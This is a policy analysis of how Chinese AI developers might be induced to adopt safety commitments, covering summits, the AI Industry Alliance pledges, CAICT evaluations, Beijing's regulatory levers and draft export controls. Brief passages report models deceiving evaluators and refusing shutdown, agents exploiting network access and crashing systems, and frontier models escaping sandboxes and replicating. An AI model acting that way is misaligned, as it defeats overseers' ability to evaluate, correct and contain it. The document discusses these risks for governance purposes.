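India formally invited China to the fourth summit, held in February 2026. It is unclear whether India also approached Chinese developers directly. The delegation announced beforehand consisted of a vice minister, heads of research institutes and academics, and NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* named no AI company among them. Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) later described China as "all but absent". The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and India and China are strategic adversaries, so it is hard to tell whether the low attendance was due to the holiday or was a deliberate snub.

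The Indian government also announced voluntary company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. No Chinese firm appears to have joined. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers.

A Chinese signature would have done little for safety. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The first promise would be awkward for developers of open-weight models, who cannot see how people use copies they run themselves. Neither promise deals with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained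 that delegates had discussed such risks in the corridors with greater urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

China endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the United States and 86 other countries and international organisations. It did so with hardly anyone at the summit, which suggests that Chinese developers' attendance mattered little to either side.

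### What a place is worth to a company

Nobody seems to have measured whether attending a summit helps a Chinese developer raise money or hire people. If it does, it should help a start-up more than Alibaba, which investors already know. This fits the Seoul commitments, where the only Chinese signatories were three start-ups and the big groups stayed out. But the big groups also have more to lose if they displease Beijing, which would produce the same pattern. MiniMax and 01.AI also joined without a public announcement, which would be odd if they wanted prestige.

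The value of an invitation also depends on how many people get one. About 100 guests came to Bletchley, so an invitation put Alibaba and Tencent in a small group with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The New Delhi summit drew hundreds of thousands of people and was open to the public for the first days, so attendance was no longer exclusive. Places beside Prime Minister Narendra Modi in the group photograph were still scarce, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stood there. They had also come to do business. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of an Indian group's data-centre unit, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to get similar opportunities in India, which banned TikTok in 2020.

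Contact with peers has some value, but much of what a company might learn at a summit is freely available. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, for its own evaluations of severe risks and didn't need a seat in the network to do so. A host can withhold only private conversations, such as a frank talk with another company's safety staff about a test that went wrong, which are more likely at a meeting of 100 people than at a trade fair.

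The third possible benefit is approval at home for representing China. Beijing cares about being represented, and Singer and colleagues think that its support for CnAISDA stems mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. But officials and professors represent China at the summits and get most of the credit. Companies have had better ways to win favour. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder met both the premier and Xi. He earned those meetings with a capable model, without making a summit pledge. China's delegates can also help developers that do not attend. Most of the Chinese developers in question release open models, and at Bletchley, Wu called for AI technologies to be open source. Around the Paris summit, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying argued that open models have safety advantages over closed ones.

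A company has to weigh these benefits against the risk of appearing to serve a Western agenda. That risk was real in 2023 and 2024, when the host kept China out of the photograph and the institutes formed their network without it. It has probably shrunk since, because the US government has turned against the summits' original purpose, and a Chinese company that signs a summit pledge today is hardly taking its side. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and in New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

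Unfortunately, the same change has made the pledges less worth signing. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese participants in Paris noticed that the emphasis had moved from safety to development and innovation. In the decision rule, P has fallen, but so has C, because the latest pledge requires almost nothing that would make a model safer. A host could now probably collect more Chinese signatures than in 2024, but each would do less for safety.

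### Invite first, or ask for the commitment first?

A host that invites a company before asking for a commitment can no longer use the invitation as leverage. Alibaba and Tencent are the best examples, since they attended the Bletchley summit and then signed nothing at Seoul. MiniMax and 01.AI signed before the Paris summit, which looks more like a trade of commitments for invitations, but there is no sign that France made signing a condition of entry. None of the Chinese signatories had to show a safety framework to attend a later summit.

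The usual reply is that exclusion removes the contact that leads to later commitments. The best support for this reply comes from Singer and colleagues, who describe how Bletchley and other international meetings exposed Chinese scientists and officials to the new safety institutes and made AI safety a more respectable subject in China. CnAISDA followed, as did the Alliance commitments, which 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, signed in December 2024. On this view, the Bletchley invitations did lead to commitments, though a year later and in a Chinese document.

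The reply is plausible, but the history doesn't prove it. Some Chinese experts had been worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control in 2021, two years before Bletchley. The Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, in a list of domestic concerns that included pandemics and cybersecurity. The people who brought ideas back to China were mostly academics. Their contact with foreigners is a good argument for inviting academics and officials, but a weaker one for inviting Alibaba without conditions.

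China had no safety institute when the network formed without it, and DigiChina thought this was at least part of the reason for its exclusion. Three months later, China had CnAISDA. If it was created partly because China wanted to join the network, then exclusion prompted Beijing to act faster than any invitation had prompted a company to. But the new institute had an English website and no staff. If membership requires only an organisation with the right name, a country can qualify without testing any models.

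A host could satisfy both arguments by inviting Chinese officials and scientists without conditions, to keep the contact, and reserving the companies' seats for developers that have published a safety framework. But each summit has a new host, and every host wants high attendance. A host therefore gains little from turning away a famous company, and the next one can invite that company again.

The next opportunity to use invitations as an inducement is the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Switzerland has made the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" one of the summit's two priorities and expects private companies to take part. The published plans do not specify which companies or on what terms. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland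 to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Switzerland could agree on a common entry rule with the UAE so that companies could not avoid it by skipping Geneva and attending in 2028 instead.

Attending the summit in Geneva is easier for a Chinese company than attending the one in New Delhi, because Switzerland has no border dispute with China and the date does not clash with Chinese New Year. The Swiss expect to spend about 6 million francs on the whole event, so a few more seats would add very little to the cost. But a company that skipped New Delhi without visible regret will not write a safety framework to attend a large conference. It might write one to join a small closed session with the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, if those companies were willing to come.

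## The 2024 AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance

Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit but did not sign the international pledge in Seoul. In December 2024, both signed the Alliance's safety commitments in China, along with DeepSeek, Huawei and 13 other companies. These commitments show what terms companies that stayed out of the international pledge were willing to accept.

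### Who ran it and who signed

China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's research institute, CAICT, runs the AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president is also the AIIA's secretary general. The companies formally regulated themselves, but through a body close to the ministry that oversees their industry. Singer considers this implicit official backing critical because industry initiatives in China usually follow the government's priorities.

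The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 "first" signatories, which implies that others could join later. They include six of the seven companies that matter most here: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. The seventh, Moonshot, is not on the list, nor is StepFun, another start-up that builds large models. The other signatories are Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group, 01.AI, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360 and two state-owned telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI unit). Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek had been on the US Entity List since 2019, so including them in a summit run by two American allies would have been awkward.

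### The six commitments

1. Companies set up a safety team with a named leader and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. They define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate safety measures" when they release open models.

2. Before releasing or updating a model, they have experts attack it to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

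3. They protect training data against poisoning, which means planting false or malicious examples in it. They also encrypt the data they handle in operation and prevent models from leaking business secrets or users' files.

4. They monitor the hardware and software that their systems run on, test them regularly by simulating break-ins, and keep an emergency plan that says who is responsible for what.

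5. They disclose how they govern safety. They also tell the public what a model can do, what it is suited to, where it falls short and what risks it carries, for example in its documentation or service agreement.

6. They do research on frontier safety, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share their findings.

The second commitment is weaker than it looks because the fields it names are the ones where customers use AI, and they don't include biology or hacking. A test that might catch bad legal advice could still pass a model that gave good advice on growing a pathogen.

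### Compared with Seoul

Singer found that the Chinese commitments sometimes use language identical to that of the Seoul commitments, and he thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired them. Both commit companies to red-teaming, being open about what their models can and cannot do, and putting someone inside the company in charge of safety.

The Alliance text has much more on data and infrastructure. Its clause on open-source safeguards is well chosen, because most of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, but it lets each company decide what is "appropriate". In July 2025, CAICT and partners including Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a UN agency called on developers to set safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, encourage responsible use and cooperate internationally, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled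 as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). These principles don't specify when a company should withhold a model's weights.

The Alliance text also applies to AI models in general, so a company whose models trail the leaders can't excuse itself by saying they are not "frontier", as it could under the Seoul text.

The Alliance text has no thresholds for severe risks and no promise to stop if a company can't keep a model's risks below them. The "baselines" in the first commitment come closest to thresholds, but each company sets its own and need not publish them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) pointed out that Seoul signatories had to act by the Paris summit, while the Alliance had set no timeline for its members.

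Some Chinese organizations have endorsed thresholds, although red lines may have looked too restrictive, as Singer suggests. Zhipu had already promised at Seoul to set thresholds. CnAISDA's founding document of February 2025, as quoted by AI Frontiers, also supports "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

### A second round or a work plan?

On 26 July 2025 CAICT released a revised text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others in Shanghai. The Chinese security site Secrss (2025) republished CAICT's notice with the full text in Chinese and English. The first five commitments are almost unchanged. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation on safety, along with public education and skills training.

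The sixth commitment changed more. Companies now promise to assess and prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk settings, which brings the text closer to the Seoul commitments. But the revision dropped the promise on loss of control, which concerned uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, and it still had no thresholds.

AI Frontiers called this a second round of commitments and noted that DeepSeek and other key companies were absent. A defender of the process objected that it was only the Alliance's plan for future work, which no company could have signed yet. The defender added that DeepSeek and other large signatories had just disclosed how they carried out the original commitments, seven months after making them.

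CAICT's notice supports the defender's main point. It lists no company signatories, and the text presents CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, as its authors, so DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of anything about DeepSeek. But the document is more than a work plan, since it consists of promises and its text calls it a code of conduct. CAICT also said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the document into practice through disclosure and testing, so CAICT probably expected the companies that had signed the six commitments to follow all seven.

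The July disclosures are some evidence of follow-through, which the Chinese signatories of the international Seoul commitments had not provided for that pledge. But the companies were describing their own conduct, and there is no sign that an outsider checked their claims.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT can do some checking itself. In April 2024, it and the Alliance launched an AI safety benchmark covering ethics, data security and model outputs. Most of the questions dealt with ordinary content rules, according to Concordia AI, but some asked about hazardous chemicals or probed for hostility to humanity.

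In July 2025 CAICT published safety assessments of 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes the assessments as tests of coding models. CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

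Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all signed the Alliance commitments, but CAICT still rated 11 of their 15 models as medium risk or worse. The commitments set no level that a model has to meet, so these ratings do not prove that any company broke a promise. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers cannot tell which models did badly, and a customer choosing a coding model cannot avoid the two that CAICT considered most dangerous. At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been in the medium or high group, however, because DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them.

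CAICT likewise reported that one Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, produced 200 per cent more harmful output when testers tried to induce it. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and it called this a new type of "content security risk". The Seoul commitments address quite different risks.

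Anonymity may keep companies cooperating, because a bad result does them little harm. For the same reason, the tests produced information but hardly any K, the decision rule's term for the benefit that depends on good conduct.

The 2026 evaluations could change this. CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests covered coding models, agents, smartphones and platforms for developing large models. A certificate is a benefit that CAICT can withhold from models that fail, so it could provide some K. But registration is voluntary, so a company can choose to enter only the models it expects to pass. Certificates would be more convincing if CAICT also named the models that failed.

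### What the companies publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases.

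Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, licence and weight availability. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for disclosures that gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had tested its model, or results for a different size or version of the same model.

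This last rule lowers the percentage. A company that releases one model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest gets credit for one release in eight. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies, since they divide and name their models differently, and stressed that they may have run tests without publishing them. It gave no figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major models, but nobody knows what share of their releases would qualify under the same rules.

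Seven of the nine companies had signed the Alliance commitments, and Moonshot and StepFun had not. The count can't show whether signing made a difference, because it begins more than three years before the commitments existed. Comparing releases before and after December 2024 would be more useful, although several other things also changed after that date.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This is more troubling than the 3.6 per cent figure because it doesn't depend on how one counts versions.

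Even so, none of this clearly breaches the Alliance commitments. The second commitment requires companies to test models, and the fifth requires them to disclose their safety measures and warn of risks, but neither requires them to publish test results. DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, simulates attacks on them and is developing internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis would not count such a statement, but it arguably satisfies the fifth commitment. A company can therefore keep these commitments without giving outsiders anything they can check.

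Official rules can also limit disclosure. In August 2026, Zhipu opened a website of security flaws that included a public ledger of those its GLM-5.3 model had found. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Zhipu later removed the ledger and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even a company that wants to disclose information needs the government's permission. But he also found that Chinese developers admit some problems in their technical papers, including agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems.

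### ByteDance's safety team

In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created a "Model-Alignment & Preparedness" department. Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the department's head, Yan Lin, answers directly to the head of Seed. The department will write rules for how models should behave, evaluate and train them, build safeguards and monitor risks. Its work also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which the Alliance commitments do not mention.

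Chinese developers have mostly left AI safety to their general security and compliance staff, and Chinese media described ByteDance's Seed as the country's first frontier lab with a separate AI safety department. Seed's existing Responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff moved into the department, and ByteDance is also hiring ten new researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Most of the jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to The News' *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, and Seed promised the team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get. If Seed keeps that promise, it will be worth more than the ten hires, because computing power used for safety research is not available for building the next model.

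This looks like the first Alliance commitment, which asks for a specialised team with a leader. But ByteDance's subsidiary signed 22 months earlier, a long delay if the signature was the cause. Seed gave a commercial reason, saying that safety is a core capability that determines whether companies can use its models at scale. ByteDance was also reorganising more widely. According to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026), in August it had reportedly formed a company-level department for AI data and safety that sits alongside Seed and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

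### The pledges on AI agents

Chinese companies have kept signing domestic pledges, most recently on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed a pact on how agents collect and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

CAICT led a broader pact, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Its 20 founders include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four concern trust between agents, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four would help the industry grow by connecting agents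 over shared infrastructure, making them compatible, spreading their use in manufacturing and commerce, and widening access to the technology.

The founders accepted oversight by industry associations and the public, but ChinaTechNews mentions no penalty or inspection. None of the measures it lists specifies when a company should withhold an agent. This was a missed opportunity, because agents had caused some of the year's worst security incidents and companies were more worried about them than in 2024.

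### Why companies signed in China and not in Seoul

The record only partly explains why companies signed the Alliance's commitments. The Seoul organisers had also approached Chinese companies, so at least some of them had a choice. One reason for signing given in the Alliance text is to earn trust. In the July 2025 revision, the English version refers to the trust of the "international community", while the Chinese version refers only to society.

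In 2019 and 2020, Alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge. According to Singer, this work became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this precedent would have wanted to take part in 2024.

The rest is inference. Because the ministry backed the pledge, signing carried little political risk at home and may have earned some goodwill, so P was probably negative. The cost of compliance, C, was low too. As Concordia AI describes, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must already put their models through a safety assessment and give regulators access before launch, so much of the required testing was not new. The pledge also didn't require companies to publish a framework or promise to stop. By the decision rule, a company should sign such a pledge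 even if the benefits are small.

Worry about AI does not seem to explain which companies signed. The heads of four Chinese start-ups discussed AI safety at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The head of Baichuan compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. Of the four companies, only Zhipu is on the Alliance's list of signatories. Moonshot's absence suggests that Beijing did not compel every important developer to sign, although the Alliance may not have asked Moonshot to.

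### Preparation or replacement

Singer thinks the domestic pledge could prepare companies for the international one. China often launches its own version of an idea before endorsing a foreign one, because policies need Chinese origins to be legitimate at home. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI followed the same order, signing the Alliance commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments two months later.

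The other 14 companies that had not already signed the Seoul commitments never did. Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek can now answer any request to sign a foreign pledge by pointing to their domestic one. But the 14 companies' absence from the Seoul list is weak evidence that the domestic pledge replaced the international one, because no company from any country has joined the list since February 2025. The summits had turned to other subjects and offered less for companies to join.

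The later Chinese texts are better evidence of whether domestic pledges were preparing companies for the Seoul commitments. If they were, each text should come closer to those commitments. The 2025 revision moved closer on misuse but further away on loss of control, and the 2026 pacts cover personal data and compatibility. None of these texts seems to have added a risk threshold in two years.

The domestic pledges probably make thresholds easier to adopt, since a company that already has a safety team and tests its models before release could adopt them much faster than one starting from nothing. A foreign government could therefore ask Alliance signatories to add only what the Chinese text lacks, namely published thresholds and a promise to stop if a model exceeds them. That would spare companies the political risk of signing a foreign document, but they would still need a new reason to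 accept the losses from holding back a model, because they already have whatever credit comes from signing.

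## What Beijing can give or withhold

The Chinese government can reward Chinese developers without US or EU approval. It decides whether a company may release a chatbot to the public, influences which models state bodies buy and who gets cheap computing, and can stop a company from selling shares abroad. Companies want these benefits, but it is less clear that any of them depends on how a company handles severe risks.

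### Permission to launch

Beijing's most direct power is over public launches. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require any company offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, the company needs the CAC's approval before it launches.

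In 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, published a document listing 31 risks that the assessment should cover, in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, and the others include discrimination and breaches of personal rights. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. In the same document, TC260 tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers.

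Filing therefore gives a company a strong reason to control what its chatbot writes about politics and only a weak one to test for severe risks. The Measures also exempt models that are not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory can build and use a dangerous model internally without filing.

### Contracts, computing, shares and leaders

State bodies are large customers for Chinese AI. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing R1 in January 2025, local governments across the country had installed it, which suggests they chose it because it was capable and fashionable, without waiting for tests of severe risks. A purchasing rule could change this by requiring, for example, one of the certificates CAICT began offering in 2026.

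Computing has become more valuable since the US rule on rented chips took effect in November. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was already late, and one source told Reuters the US restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

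Beijing can only partly replace what these companies lose, because Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough capacity for training. A developer might well accept outside safety tests in return for a place on a large Huawei cluster. But the support that has attracted most attention rewarded companies for backing the domestic chip industry. In 2025, several local governments reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. Using computing capacity as an inducement also limits what other developers can use, since a cluster that Moonshot is using is unavailable to Alibaba.

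Control over share listings gives Beijing more leverage than is obvious. Chinese companies must file with the securities regulator before listing abroad, including in Hong Kong, and the authorities can block a listing on national security grounds. They can also punish a company afterwards. Days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app, and it later fined Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. The dispute was about data, but Chinese executives would have seen a broader warning in it. Listings are limited as a reward for safety because a company needs to list only once, so Beijing loses most of its leverage once trading begins.

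The government gives up almost nothing by granting access to leaders, and it can repeat or withdraw the favour at any time. But in the best-known recent example, DeepSeek's founder met the premier and Xi after a technical success.

### A part in writing the rules

A company can also earn a say in the rules that will later bind it. The best precedent is the Alliance's work in 2019 and 2020. Its 2019 draft self-discipline pledge asked companies to keep AI safe and controllable, make it more transparent and protect privacy. The binding rules that grew out of this work included rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, require companies to file influential algorithms with the CAC and let users switch recommendations off. The deepfake rules, in force since January 2023, require labels on deepfakes that might mislead people.

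A company that expects a pledge to become law has a reason to comply early. Let q be its estimate of the chance that this happens, A the extra cost of meeting the law in a hurry, and E the cost of complying before anyone has to. Early compliance pays when

qA > E

If there is a one-in-two chance that compliance will become mandatory, and a rushed adjustment would then cost a company 10 million yuan, it is worth spending up to 5 million yuan to comply early. A company in the working group may also get a definition it can accept, though it gets that benefit for taking part, whether or not it changes its conduct.

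The precedent is a single case, and the later rules applied to every company, including those that had not signed. It also concerned recommendations and fake videos, which Beijing had its own political reasons to regulate. For severe risks, q is probably highest with AI agents. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A policy issued in May 2026 had already listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and directed developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents. The companies that signed the Wuzhen convention on agents in November may therefore be preparing for a law they expect.

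Companies also take part in more technical drafting. According to ITHome, the commerce ministry said it had consulted major companies before publishing its export-control proposal in October 2026. Companies helped TC260 write its latest safety framework.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. The CAC guided the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Unlike the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, this is a national document covering all kinds of AI, and it doesn't commit any particular company to anything.

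TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and secondary effects on society. Its preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also describes models beginning to improve themselves recursively, and raises the possibility that the technology could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

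Earlier versions also raised this concern. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2024 version did not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and that the 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. The third version is more practical. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that it discusses real cases of models deceiving their evaluators and refusing to shut down. For agents, it recommends giving each one a unique identity and only the permissions its task needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and removing all of an agent's credentials when it is retired.

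The Framework is guidance, and China's foreign ministry described its contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Its influence comes later, as officials turn its ideas into national standards and then into rules for particular industries. It also contains one possible inducement, which OhmyNews describes as a regulatory sandbox for trying out new AI under supervision, with entry criteria for each field and conditions under which a company escapes liability. Protection from liability would benefit companies, and a regulator could reserve it for those that test for severe risks and report what they find. Whether it does so will depend on the detailed rules.

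### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that companies would be barred from exporting and 17 that they would need a licence to export.

The prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also covers high-performance agents used in such settings, models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law), and certain systems for detecting deepfakes in cross-border data. The restricted group includes AI that helps find security flaws, advanced agents, some chip designs, and technology for linking more than 10,000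 AI chips, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Developers will care most about the restriction on frontier models. It covers a model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, number of users' requests, training efficiency or safety.

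The first condition affects nobody yet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold. The second condition already covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The two conditions can give different results because many Chinese models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token (a short piece of text). Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The Qwen model's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure assumed only for illustration, the total would be 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^25. That is far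 below the compute limit, although the model is well over the size limit.

The third condition is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't name a ranking. Colville points out that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a small model by the standards of the other two conditions, tops the usage list of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

A company whose technology is on the restricted list would then have to determine whether that technology is leaving China. Foreign customers can use a restricted model without a licence through a website, an app or an API (which lets their software send requests to the model), or by running a lightweight version on their own device. But installing the full model on servers abroad counts as an export. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, even if it would otherwise be prohibited.

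The ministry promises "automatic licences" for new open-source releases of restricted technology, for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and for work on international standards. The prohibited technologies would not qualify. Companies could export once they had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville notes that no such procedure exists yet for technology, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

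Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered smoothly and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

The controls were still a proposal when Akin described them on 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments. A source told Reuters that approval could come before the end of 2026, according to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026). The previous revision took longer. It opened for comment on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*), and the ministries issued the final text on 15 July (copy published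 by Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department). At the same pace, the AI controls would be issued in late April 2027.

### What an export gate could reward

A licence to publish model weights is a better inducement than most that Western governments can offer. Open-weight releases brought Chinese developers their foreign users, so the companies value the freedom to publish. The ministry can refuse one company and approve another, and it would decide before the developer publishes the weights, which is the right time to act. It could supply K, the benefit that depends on conduct, for instance by giving an automatic licence to a developer whose model had passed independent tests for hacking and biological misuse, and sending everyone else through the slower procedure.

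The ban on malicious code already resembles a red line. According to Colville, its benchmarks include high success rates at evading defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating, which are close to the capabilities Western safety frameworks try to measure. But the draft would only stop companies from exporting such a system. They could still build it and use it in China.

As drafted, the controls could discourage safety work. Companies judge for themselves whether a technology falls under the registration rule. A developer that carefully measures its model's hacking skills may produce evidence that it needs a licence or cannot export the model at all, while one that runs no tests can more easily claim not to know. A high place in a safety ranking could also bring a model under the controls. According to ChinaTalk, the exemption for public technology creates an incentive to rush out large models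 before the rule becomes final.

There is also no guarantee that officials would use the new mechanism for safety. Colville says the ministry's slow handling of ordinary export licences for rare earths in 2025 crippled supplies abroad. He thinks the new mechanism could likewise delay, block or channel AI releases, although he expects monitoring to be the priority for now. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue after Washington threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk links the rule on changes of ownership to Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore and been sold to Meta before Beijing reversed the sale.

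The ministry's list of favours includes easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. That would reward a government for joining, regardless of how its developers behave. A company that wanted quick approval might sensibly spend money on good relations with the ministry before spending any on biology tests.

### Obedience and safety

The same worry applies to everything Beijing offers. Beijing can block a developer's launch if its chatbot writes the wrong thing about the Communist Party, and TC260 has given developers a pass mark to aim for, but a developer that never tests whether its model helps with biological weapons runs no comparable risk. According to OhmyNews, even Framework 3.0 lists threats to ideological security and counts supply chains cut by foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI.

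Officials care about more than obedience. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned of frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, according to The Standard. The government also has a selfish reason to worry about hacking, because an uncontrolled agent could damage Chinese power grids and ministries as easily as foreign ones.

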